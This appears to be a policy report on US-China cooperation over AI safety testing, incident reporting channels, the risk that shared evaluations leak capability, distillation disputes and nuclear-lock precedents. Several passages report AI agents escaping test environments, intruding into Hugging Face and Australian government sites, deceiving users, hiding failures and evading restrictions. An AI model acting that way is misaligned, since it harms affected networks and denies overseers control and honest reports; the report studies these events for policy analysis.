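The lag between American and Chinese models gives defenders warning without Chinese officials having to tell them what is coming. If Chinese open-weight models trail American ones by four to eight months, the models that leading American laboratories have this autumn are the best forecast of what attackers will be able to download next spring. Anthropic acted on this reasoning in April, when it gave its Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues recount that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived with similar capabilities.

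This forecast is wrong if a Chinese model takes the lead in some field, which may already have happened on a few measures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November trial by an Israeli security firm, which planted 14 flaws in each of several new web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five American models in the trial. The firm tested the models inside its own attack software and included nothing from Anthropic, so the result is weak evidence of a general Chinese lead, though it does show how much a ranking can depend on the test.

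### What these tests cannot see

Western testers can't test a model until they have access to it. Suppose a Chinese company finishes training a model in March and releases it in August. For five months its own engineers can use the model, as can any state agency the company chooses to serve, while CAISI has nothing to test. If the company then offers the model only as an online service, outsiders can question it only through whatever filters the company has added, and they can't retrain it as a well-funded attacker would. If the company never releases the model, CAISI may not learn that it exists.

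Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) calls China's progress toward the frontier one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. Even full public release of a model may not remove the uncertainty, because the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in its joint report that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

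Faster testing would not close these gaps. The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to a Chinese translation of its proposal on the website Huxiu. That would shorten the wait after a release and would not require China's consent, but the 72 hours would begin only when the model comes out.

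If Beijing keeps its most sensitive models inside China, as the tiered policy described by Cheung and Wang implies, Western networks will face fewer dangerous downloadable models, but Western testers will be unable to examine the models that matter most. A capability warning from the Chinese side would then be more useful than it is today.

### How an incident channel would work

The two governments have agreed on a channel for incidents without publishing any rules for it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, and each devotes one sentence to the channel. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert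 system for AI safety* that Bessent did not explain how Washington's proposed notification system would work.

The negotiators would first have to define an incident. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A definition based on intent would probably fail. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets by cyber means "with the intent" of helping their companies. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, says the promise soon collapsed because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A definition based on effects would be easier to apply. It might cover any unauthorised entry by an AI system into the other country's government networks or critical infrastructure, whoever or whatever caused it.

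Companies learn of an incident first, so a government can report only what they have told it. China may be better placed here than the United States. Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that China's 2025 rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not necessarily to the public. The United States has no general law that requires disclosure of every such incident. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacks a key element, the involvement of private companies.

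The receiver of a warning must be on duty, able to understand a technical message and able to reach the operator of the affected network within the hour. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but a finance ministry does not usually have staff on call overnight for network intrusions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides need named contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. An exchange on assessment could help with the classification, since a shared list of severe risks would let a sender mark a message "category one" and expect the receiver to know what that means.

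If an American company's agent left its test environment and entered the network of a power company in Sichuan, a useful message would state when the agent got in, which IP addresses it used, which machines it accessed, whether the company has shut it down, and who the Chinese engineers can call. It would leave out the model's design and the test that went wrong.

The receiver could check most of this without trusting the sender. The power company's own logs would show whether traffic came from those addresses at those times and whether it stopped at the time given in the message, though not why the agent was there. This makes an incident notice easier to believe than a report on an unreleased model, which the receiver cannot check independently.

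### Accidents that look like attacks

Several incidents in 2026 showed how serious that problem could become. In one, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an attack that OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July.

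If the victim in the same sequence were a Chinese grid operator, its engineers would see hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American infrastructure. They would ask the foreign ministry to call Washington, and Washington would ask the American laboratories, which for a week would answer sincerely that they knew nothing about it. To Beijing, that denial would look the same as one from a government that had ordered the attack. The Straits Times reported that researcher Christopher LaRoche considers it unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

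A sender can report over a hotline only what it already knows. To send a notice on the first day rather than the ninth, a developer would have to record what its agents do and check the records as they come in. Testing procedures include rules on monitoring during tests, so this is one way that agreeing on procedures would directly improve incident warning.

A company's reluctance to report an incident can delay a notice as much as its ignorance of the incident. Homeland Security Newswire reports that OpenAI agents also entered Australian government websites without permission, and that the company's chief strategy officer later apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He acknowledged that OpenAI should have told the Australian government sooner. Australia is a close American ally, and a company and its lawyers would have more reason to hesitate before telling China about an embarrassing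 accident inside a Chinese network.

There is no public evidence that Chinese agents have escaped in the same way. In September Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions, but found no sign that any had independently escaped their operators' control, according to The Straits Times. If one had, outsiders might not hear about it. Z.ai kept a public list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said future findings would appear in state databases. Homeland Security Newswire infers that the government may stop Chinese laboratories from disclosing information they want to share.

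That inference strengthens the case for an official channel. If Chinese companies report accidents to the state and the state keeps the reports private, Western researchers may miss a serious accident even if they read everything Z.ai publishes. Another government can get the reports only by asking the Chinese state for them.

A government caught in a deliberate intrusion could also abuse the channel by blaming a runaway agent. The best protection is to expect it to supply details that a real attacker would be reluctant to give away, such as the full list of compromised machines and the means of removing the intruder. Sharing these would end a real attacker's access, whereas a government that had suffered a genuine accident would want the intruder removed anyway.

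### What a capability warning has to contain

A warning about a model's abilities is harder to use than an incident notice because it usually arrives as a score, which may not show how the model succeeded. The firm Irregular, for example, asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, the model had drawn on code memorized from training, Help Net Security reports. Sometimes the memorized code gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. The raw success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well GLM-5.3 would do against software it had never seen.

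Smaller testing choices also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI's results on a common programming test tend to be lower than other testers', which it attributes to differences in instructions, software tools and computing budget. CAISI also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models when measuring their capabilities. A tester who left those safeguards on would report a lower score for the same model, and a foreign government might mistake the difference for a real gap in ability.

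Public tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in its own software and scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, while its later report with UK AISI gives 24%. A gap that small would hardly mislead the recipient of a score, which could also run the same public tasks on models it already had. No such comparison is possible for the most sensitive biological tests, because each tester keeps its own private for good reason.

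One remedy would be to start with a model that both sides can download. Suppose Chinese and American testers each run their private cyber tests on GLM-5.3, and it scores 20% on the Chinese test and 40% on the American one. If the Chinese side later reports 35% for an unreleased model, the Americans would at least know that this is well above GLM-5.3 on the same scale, without having seen any of the Chinese test items. The comparison would still be rough, because two tests that rank one model similarly may rank the next one differently, and a tester can try less hard the second time. CAISI did something similar when it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly.

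A usable warning would therefore have to state the model's version, the number of attempts, whether the safeguards were on, which tools the model had and how much computing power it could use. A sender could give these details without revealing the prompts or training that brought out the result. The receiver could use them to judge how seriously to take the number, but not whether it was reported honestly, which is a question for the verification of Chinese reports.

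A private channel would give earlier warning when a Chinese company preferred to stay quiet about a model's capabilities and Beijing decided to tell Washington anyway. It would have added almost nothing in August, when Z.ai gave the public two weeks' notice of GLM-5.3's hacking skills, as Axios reported at the time. Beijing might plausibly warn Washington about a model that could help a terrorist group make a pathogen, since China would suffer too, but it is very unlikely to do so for a model that gives the Chinese armed forces a better way into American networks. Of the three goods, a capability warning therefore depends most on the two governments seeing the same groups as threats.

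A small survey by Kimmel suggests the same. He asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six participants in unofficial dialogues on AI safety, to rate twelve topics for official talks. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors ranked near the top when he combined the ratings for value and feasibility. But the former officials gave only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software, better than even odds of productive talks. The survey had only thirteen respondents, most of them drawn from Kimmel's own contacts, so its results are informed guesses. The former officials' pessimism still deserves some weight because they had seen such talks fail.

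### What talks reveal, and to whom

Some former officials would hold the talks even if they produced no formal warnings. Jeannette Chu, the senior export-control officer at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argues that conversation is how Washington gets "visibility into where China is going". Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports her view that a government that shuts itself out can no longer understand Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

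Chinese laboratories' papers are fairly revealing, although managers and officials decide what goes into them. Those released in 2026 show agents cheating and trying to break out of contained tests, according to Homeland Security Newswire. In a meeting, an American official could also learn things that a good analyst would struggle to get from the papers, such as which ministry speaks with authority, which questions make the delegation uncomfortable, and whether anyone on the Chinese side has read the laboratories' tests.

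The Chinese delegation would also learn from the exchange. If an American official asks three detailed questions about models that design toxins and none about models that attack power grids, a careful listener may infer where American testers have found something alarming or where they lack a good test. Chu's argument, which Chinese officials can read in the South China Morning Post, gives Beijing a reason for caution, since she values the talks partly as a way to find weaknesses that the United States could exploit.

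Exchanging general insights would probably still favour the West. American laboratories and institutes already publish much of what they know about their models' dangers, while Chinese laboratories often withhold the details of their internal safety tests. If both sides answered basic questions about procedure equally openly, the West would learn more than China. But equal openness is an optimistic assumption, and the trade becomes less favourable to the West once the questions move from how a government organises its tests to how a laboratory gets the best performance from a model.

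More insight into Chinese AI may not produce calmer decisions either. Western tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes a persistent fear in Washington that China has a hidden advantage the benchmarks do not capture. A Chinese official's assurance that no such advantage exists would hardly dispel that fear. A laboratory visit or a candid answer about a failed test might do more, but someone who suspects concealment could think these were staged.

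### False warnings and unanswered calls

China could exaggerate a warning to make its laboratories look stronger or to encourage Americans to slow down, and it could stay silent to avoid new export controls. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of every 100 unreleased Chinese models are dangerous, and that Beijing warns Washington about 6 of those 10 and about 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Then 6 of every 15 warnings would be correct, so a warning would raise the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 40%, which would justify some precautions. Silence would lower it only to about 5%, since 4 of the 85 models without a warning would be dangerous. Western governments would therefore be unwise to cut their own testing just because they had received no warning.

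Direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. During the spy-balloon crisis of 2023, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for such moments. The Chinese military did not connect the call, as Kimmel recounts. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok. The 1999 case resembles the AI problem because one side urgently needed to say that an attack had been an accident.

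China has also suspended whole series of meetings to show displeasure. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China halted the maritime safety talks that the US and Chinese militaries had held under a 1998 agreement. The talks resumed 20 months later, in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. They were still suspended during the balloon crisis.

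Military contacts have improved. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026). These contacts took place while the two presidents were on good terms, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone would answer during a dispute over Taiwan.

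The AI channel is also vulnerable because it grew out of the trade talks. If the trade truce lapses in January, the officials who run the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs and rare earths. A line between technical duty officers, with a test call every week, would be more likely to survive that dispute. If several test calls in a row were missed, each government would learn early that it could not count on the line. Losing the line does the most harm when a government has delayed its own defensive measures because it expected a call.

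## How sharing test methods could leak capability

Unlike an incident notice, a test method might help its reader build a better model, because some of what testers do to measure a dangerous skill also strengthens it. A capability leak, meaning a gain in a rival's AI capability that results from something shared for safety, is the most direct way an exchange with China could harm Western security. The risk is easy to exaggerate, though, since Chinese developers already learn a great deal from American models and publications.

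### How a test becomes a tool

Automated test environments are the clearest case of a test method that could leak capability. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. An automated test environment supplies both the task and the scoring program. A test of how well a model helps with offensive cyber operations could therefore also be used to make the model better at this, as the American research institute RAND pointed out in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025).

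Training works best on tasks that a model solves some of the time, because the developer can then compare good attempts with bad ones. In the water-utility example, a model that reaches the pump controller in 4% of attempts produces 40 successes in every 1,000 attempts, while one that never reaches it produces nothing to learn from unless the program also credits partial progress. An old test may therefore still be useful to a rival. The simulated company network that the British and American institutes used in July is nearly too easy for the best American models, but it is about the right difficulty for training a model like Kimi K3, which completed roughly half the steps on average.

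A model trained on a single test network learns a narrow skill, and after long training it may only memorise the route. A program that generates thousands of different networks would be far more valuable to a developer. If the other side asks for "the test environment", a negotiator should ask whether it means a single network or the program that generates them.

Such environments have become more valuable as more computing power has gone to post-training, the work done on a model after its first large training run. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024, and a projection that it would take 55% by late 2026. Qian adds that Chinese laboratories still buy specialised training data and environments, so a Western government that handed over a good environment would be giving them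 something they pay for.

Elicitation methods leak capability faster because they need no new training run. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and is now built into some reasoning models. In the utility example, better elicitation raised the success rate from 4% to 28%, which multiplies the odds of success by about nine. On CAISI's ability scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, that is a gain of nearly 390 points from the same model. A developer that learned the method could use it the same week. The tools that keep a model on track during a long intrusion would probably also help it through a long programming job.

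Tests of an AI model's biological and nuclear capabilities can themselves contain sensitive knowledge. A good question about laboratory work may have an answer that only specialists know, and a list of such questions shows which steps experts think would stop a novice. The Chinese state has its own specialists and may learn little from such a list. Leaks are the greater danger, because each new copy is handled by more officials, contractors and company engineers, any of whom could lose it or pass it on.

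Realistic cyber tests raise a similar problem. Bucknall and colleagues note that estimating the threat AI poses to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. If testers copied a real American utility's network instead of inventing one, sharing the test would reveal how that network is laid out.

Even a bare test result can help a rival by showing that a difficult capability is achievable, which helps its engineers decide whether to spend six months pursuing it. Bucknall and colleagues raise a related concern that an actor who wants a dangerous capability can use the test's scores to check whether it is making progress.

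People also pass on know-how in conversation. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) names two possible downsides of unofficial talks: spreading information about how to build AI systems with more offensive or dual-use capability, and unintentionally disclosing capabilities. Suppose a Chinese tester mentions that a laboratory's agents lose track of a task after an hour, and an American colleague, trying to help, describes how her team solved the problem. It may not occur to either of them that this is a leak. American officials and politicians made much graver allegations about contacts between nuclear laboratories in the 1990s.

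Access to an unreleased model is the most direct way capability could leak, because testers can record the model's answers and train another model on them, which developers call distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax was collecting answers from Claude when Anthropic released a new version, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Early access for testing would give a company that does this a head start of several weeks.

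### Which topics specialists consider safe

Bucknall and colleagues set out four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help the rival catch up with the leader, expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, or give a partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a back door in jointly built software. They then rated four areas of research against these risks.

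| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
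| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are relatively safe to share because they mostly contain what everyone involved already knows, and negotiators can leave out any subject that touches national security. The remaining danger is political, since states and companies have sometimes used standard-setting to advance their own interests.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a training run used. These checks confirm something the owner already knows, so they rarely make a model better. The parties can also agree beforehand which properties to check. But an inspector in a data centre may see how it is secured, and a partner who helps design the checking system may leave themselves a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in public and paying people who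 find flaws.

Evaluations rate worse because they involve elicitation, specialist knowledge and sometimes access to the model. Even so, no area was rated above "moderate". Bucknall and colleagues think elicitation research has a minimal effect on the global frontier compared with work aimed directly at improving models. They also think it unlikely that a partner could misuse a joint test unnoticed, and they say governments need not avoid cooperating on evaluations.

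These ratings are specialists' judgements, not measurements, and they cover risks without weighing benefits. They are also too coarse to judge a concrete proposal, because "evaluations" includes four of the six kinds of exchange, from a score on a published model to early access to a secret one. Bucknall and colleagues point out that rivals can lower the risk by choosing harmless subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce biased text. That is of little use to governments that want to test whether a model can help with weapons.

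Sharing only the software that runs tests, and not the tests themselves, probably avoids the risks of sharing elicitation methods or a clear measure of progress. China can already download Britain's software of this kind without talks.

RAND divides the field more simply, into technical and non-technical topics, and prefers the non-technical ones because safety techniques can turn into capability in several ways. Some techniques serve both safety and capability from the start, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, which can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom. Others can be repurposed, like the cyber test. Still others produce insights that engineers later use elsewhere. For example, research into the inner workings of models aims mainly at safety, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would particularly help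 developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese companies are.

The topics RAND considers safer include risk-management frameworks, "red lines" for dangerous behaviour, and lessons from setting up a testing institute. RAND thinks the United States could learn from China too. When it published its argument in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, with which the United States had less experience.

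RAND also worries that militaries might use safer systems more boldly, just as a driver with better seatbelts and brakes may drive faster. Suppose a Chinese military system fails seriously twice in every 10,000 uses, and an American technique halves that rate. If commanders then use the system three times as often, failures rise from two to three. According to RAND, American policymakers refused to share a nuclear safety technology with Pakistan partly because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

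This argument is stronger for some tests than for others. Learning how to keep an agent from leaving its assigned network might make a model more dependable in a military command system, while learning that a model can help a novice make a toxin does not. That kind of network monitoring would also make an incident channel work faster. RAND concedes that some non-technical topics could have the same effect as technical ones, so separating the two does not fully protect against it.

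In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposes starting closer to the technical side, with testing for extreme risks. He sets much the same limits as Knight and Singer on sharing prompting tactics and biological knowledge. He adds that the US government should work closely with AI developers so that officials do not accidentally give away secrets. This is sensible because officials may not recognise a valuable detail, but Singer warns that the companies have their own interests.

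The broad agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks. Singer is one of Bucknall's co-authors, and two others worked at RAND.

### What Chinese developers take already

A leak matters only to the extent that it gives China something it could not easily get otherwise. By American accounts, Chinese companies have been getting a great deal through distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a US House committee, according to Just Security, that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around its access restrictions.

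Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses and account data, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. But Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with the accused companies, supports export controls on chips, and argues that China's apparent progress depends in significant part on what these companies have extracted from American models.

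In September, the US government also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies said the companies accused so far had taken billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) since late 2024, and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of this. Z.ai alone had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies also claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable to train Kimi K3, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale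 campaigns*.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common, neutral technique, and said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms, but said it was still willing to talk about AI. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the reports and that China's progress came from self-reliance and open cooperation (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026)).

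The Chinese side has a point about double standards. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate method when developers use it on their own models. It objects to the fake accounts, the breach of its terms and the scale.

Chinese officials were slightly more flexible in private. At a July meeting in Chengdu, they told American officials that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The article, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. Beijing encourages distillation in general but does not tell companies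 to use it on American models.

Accounts differ on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities might not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

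A shared set of a few hundred test tasks looks trivial next to 16 million exchanges. Chinese companies also have substitutes for the more useful parts of a test. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which is the job a scoring program does in an automated test. Anthropic also says distillers use its models to generate tens of thousands of training tasks.

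The comparison is less reassuring for the most dangerous subjects. The distillation campaigns Anthropic described targeted general skills such as reasoning, programming and software tool use. An American model with working safeguards should refuse to produce much of what a weapons test contains, so distillation is probably a poor way to obtain that material. A private biological test would therefore add almost nothing to China's general AI progress, but it might help China in the one field where the West least wants it to gain. The risk from sharing cyber tests falls in between, since Z.ai could already run public benchmarks with more than 2,000 tasks.

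Western laboratories publish much of the rest themselves. The leading American developers publish their safety frameworks and usually release test results with a major new model. A Chinese developer can learn what is achievable by reading these and the British and American institutes' reports, without attending a meeting.

Chinese testers may also reach similar results on their own. Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered Shanghai AI Laboratory's findings on extreme risks similar to his company's.

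Know-how also spreads when researchers work with foreign colleagues or move abroad. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent partner of American researchers on AI safety papers. Some engineers do move, though less often than American fears suggest. In research cited by Qian, 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. But those who returned to China include Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. One such researcher probably brings back more know-how than a delegation could learn in a week of talks about procedure.

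All this reduces the likely harm from an exchange, but sharing everything would still be unsafe. The companies that Washington accuses of harvesting American models are the most likely to use anything a Chinese delegation brings home. A Western government should assume that they will use whatever helps them, regardless of what the agreement says about its purpose.

### What a few months of lead are worth

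A leak would reduce the American lead, but estimates of that lead, at four to eight months, are too imprecise to reveal a small reduction, such as two weeks. For GLM-5.3 alone, CAISI's and Epoch AI's figures differ by two to three months, which is more than the reduction most plausible leaks from an exchange on testing would cause.

Two weeks would still be a real loss, about 12% of a four-month lead or 6% of an eight-month one. In cyber security, for example, the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had from April to late August, when GLM-5.3's weights became public, to find their more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. That is about 500 a week, so if the weights had been released two weeks earlier, attackers could have had GLM-5.3 while defenders had yet to find some 1,000 of those flaws. The pace was surely uneven, and finding a flaw does not fix it, but this rough estimate gives a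 useful order of magnitude.

RAND gives a more general reason to protect a short lead. It accepts that China's skilled researchers will eventually discover most of what the Americans know, so secrecy only delays them. But it argues that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. If AI systems speed up AI research, models developed six months apart could belong to very different generations.

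The lead also limits how far American laboratories can slow down for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. By that reasoning, each week of the lead lost through leaks leaves American laboratories one week less for careful testing.

Qian doubts that anyone applies this reasoning consistently. Several people in Washington said that tighter controls on China would widen the lead and make slowing down more comfortable. When Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. The range of policies aimed at slowing China suggested that the answer was "the larger, the better". If so, no lead will be large enough to permit a slowdown, and even a small leak will be reason to refuse an exchange.

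Both arguments can be right. An extra week of lead has value even if nobody can say how long a lead would be enough. But Qian's point does show that protecting the lead isn't sufficient reason to reject every exchange. A rule against anything that might shorten the lead would also stop American companies from publishing their test results, which hardly anyone proposes. A government should weigh any expected loss of lead, which is close to zero for some exchanges, against the expected gain in safety.

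The chip shortage further reduces the harm from leaking a training environment. Qian considers advanced chips and memory the main limit on Chinese AI. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power, so a company that obtains a new environment must divert computing power from other work to use it. Leaking an elicitation method or a more efficient design would do more harm, because either one helps a developer get more from the chips it has.

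### Protections and their price

The simplest protection is for each side to withhold its test items and describe the test only in general terms, such as the subject, the number of tasks and the scoring method. The other side then can't repeat the test, and can judge its difficulty only roughly, by comparing both sides' scores on a published model such as GLM-5.3. This protection removes much of the benefit of sharing in biology, where Western methods are most likely to be new, because a Chinese developer without a good biological test would still lack one.

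Testers can also exchange harmless proxies, such as a safe laboratory procedure that is about as difficult as a dangerous one. But a proxy can make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a developer has filtered hazardous material out of its training data, its model may do well on the safe procedure and know almost nothing about the dangerous one. The developer would then get no credit for the filtering, which is one of the best safeguards available.

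Sharing results without methods keeps elicitation techniques secret, but the receiver cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. A government could hide still more by reporting success rates only in broad ranges, such as 10% to 30%. A model that improved from 11% to 29% would then appear unchanged.

Secure test environments, which run an evaluation while keeping the test data private, may eventually prevent some of these losses. Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations. In principle, a Chinese model could take a Western test without its developer seeing the questions. This would suit tests that a computer can score, but not trials with human participants, and both governments would have to trust the equipment. The demonstrations were also between friendly parties, which is far from showing that the method would work between rivals.

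Delay also offers some protection. A government can withhold a result until the model is public, or a method until its own laboratories have moved on to newer ones. But a result shared after public release no longer provides the early warning that makes it valuable, and a method that is outdated at home may still help a developer who is six months behind.

The ratings below are based on the leak routes, the alternatives China already has and the available protections. They assume that Western bodies share real material and that Chinese developers will see it.

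| Kind of exchange | Leak risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories and thresholds | Very low | They describe what to worry about, not how to build or test it |
| Testing and reporting procedures | Low | Most are public already; the risk rises when experts explain how they solved a technical problem |
| Results on named models | Low for released models, moderate for unreleased ones | Scores for released models are often public; early scores show a rival what is achievable |
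| Test items and automated test environments | Low if already public, high for private cyber and biological material | Environments can train a model, and items can contain specialist knowledge |
| Elicitation methods | High | They improve an existing model at once and need no new chips |
| Access to unreleased models | Very high | A tester can collect the answers and train a rival model on them |

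The rating for private cyber environments is the most open to dispute, because Z.ai already has so much material for cyber testing that one more simulated network might add very little. Companies already buy and sell training environments, so before offering one to Beijing, a Western government could estimate its value by asking several American developers what they would pay for it.

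## What earlier technical exchanges between rivals produced

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons from the 1960s on. A theft or an unauthorised launch in a rival's arsenal could have killed millions of Americans, but the people who knew how to prevent one also knew how American warheads worked. The United States described one safety device to the Soviet Union but refused the same help to China and Pakistan. In the 1990s it approved a programme with Chinese nuclear laboratories, which collapsed amid accusations of spying.

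### The permissive action link

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It blocks the detonation circuit until someone enters the right code, so a thief or rogue officer can't set the weapon off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which allied forces would have fired in a war.

Suppose a lock has a four-digit code, which allows 10,000 combinations. A thief who tries one every ten seconds will open it within about 28 hours. If the lock disables itself after five wrong attempts, his chance of success falls to 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. An engineer can design a lock from this explanation without seeing an American one or learning anything about the warhead it protects.

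American officials could therefore tell Moscow about the locks in public. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a speech at an arms-control conference in Michigan, partly so that the Soviet government would hear of them. The Soviet Union later had locks on its weapons too, though it is hard to say how much the speech contributed. RAND also credits a history of contact between the two countries' experts, which may have helped persuade Soviet listeners that the idea wasn't a trick.

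China got a different answer, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, and he took the request to Washington. The Energy Department refused, citing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. The legal argument looks weak, because the treaty forbids helping new countries get the bomb but counts China among the five established nuclear powers. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had obtained help with the locks from Russia.

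Pakistan is not one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the legal objection to sharing weapon locks was stronger there. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its weapons but withheld the locks, partly for fear that they would make the weapons readier to use. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon.

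### Why a simple lock was easier to share

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that these outcomes depended on the complexity of the technology. A government can share a simple device by describing the general idea, but a complex one depends on know-how that experts pick up only by working together closely, which may expose secrets about the weapon itself. The experts on both sides therefore need to know each other well enough beforehand to judge what they can safely discuss.

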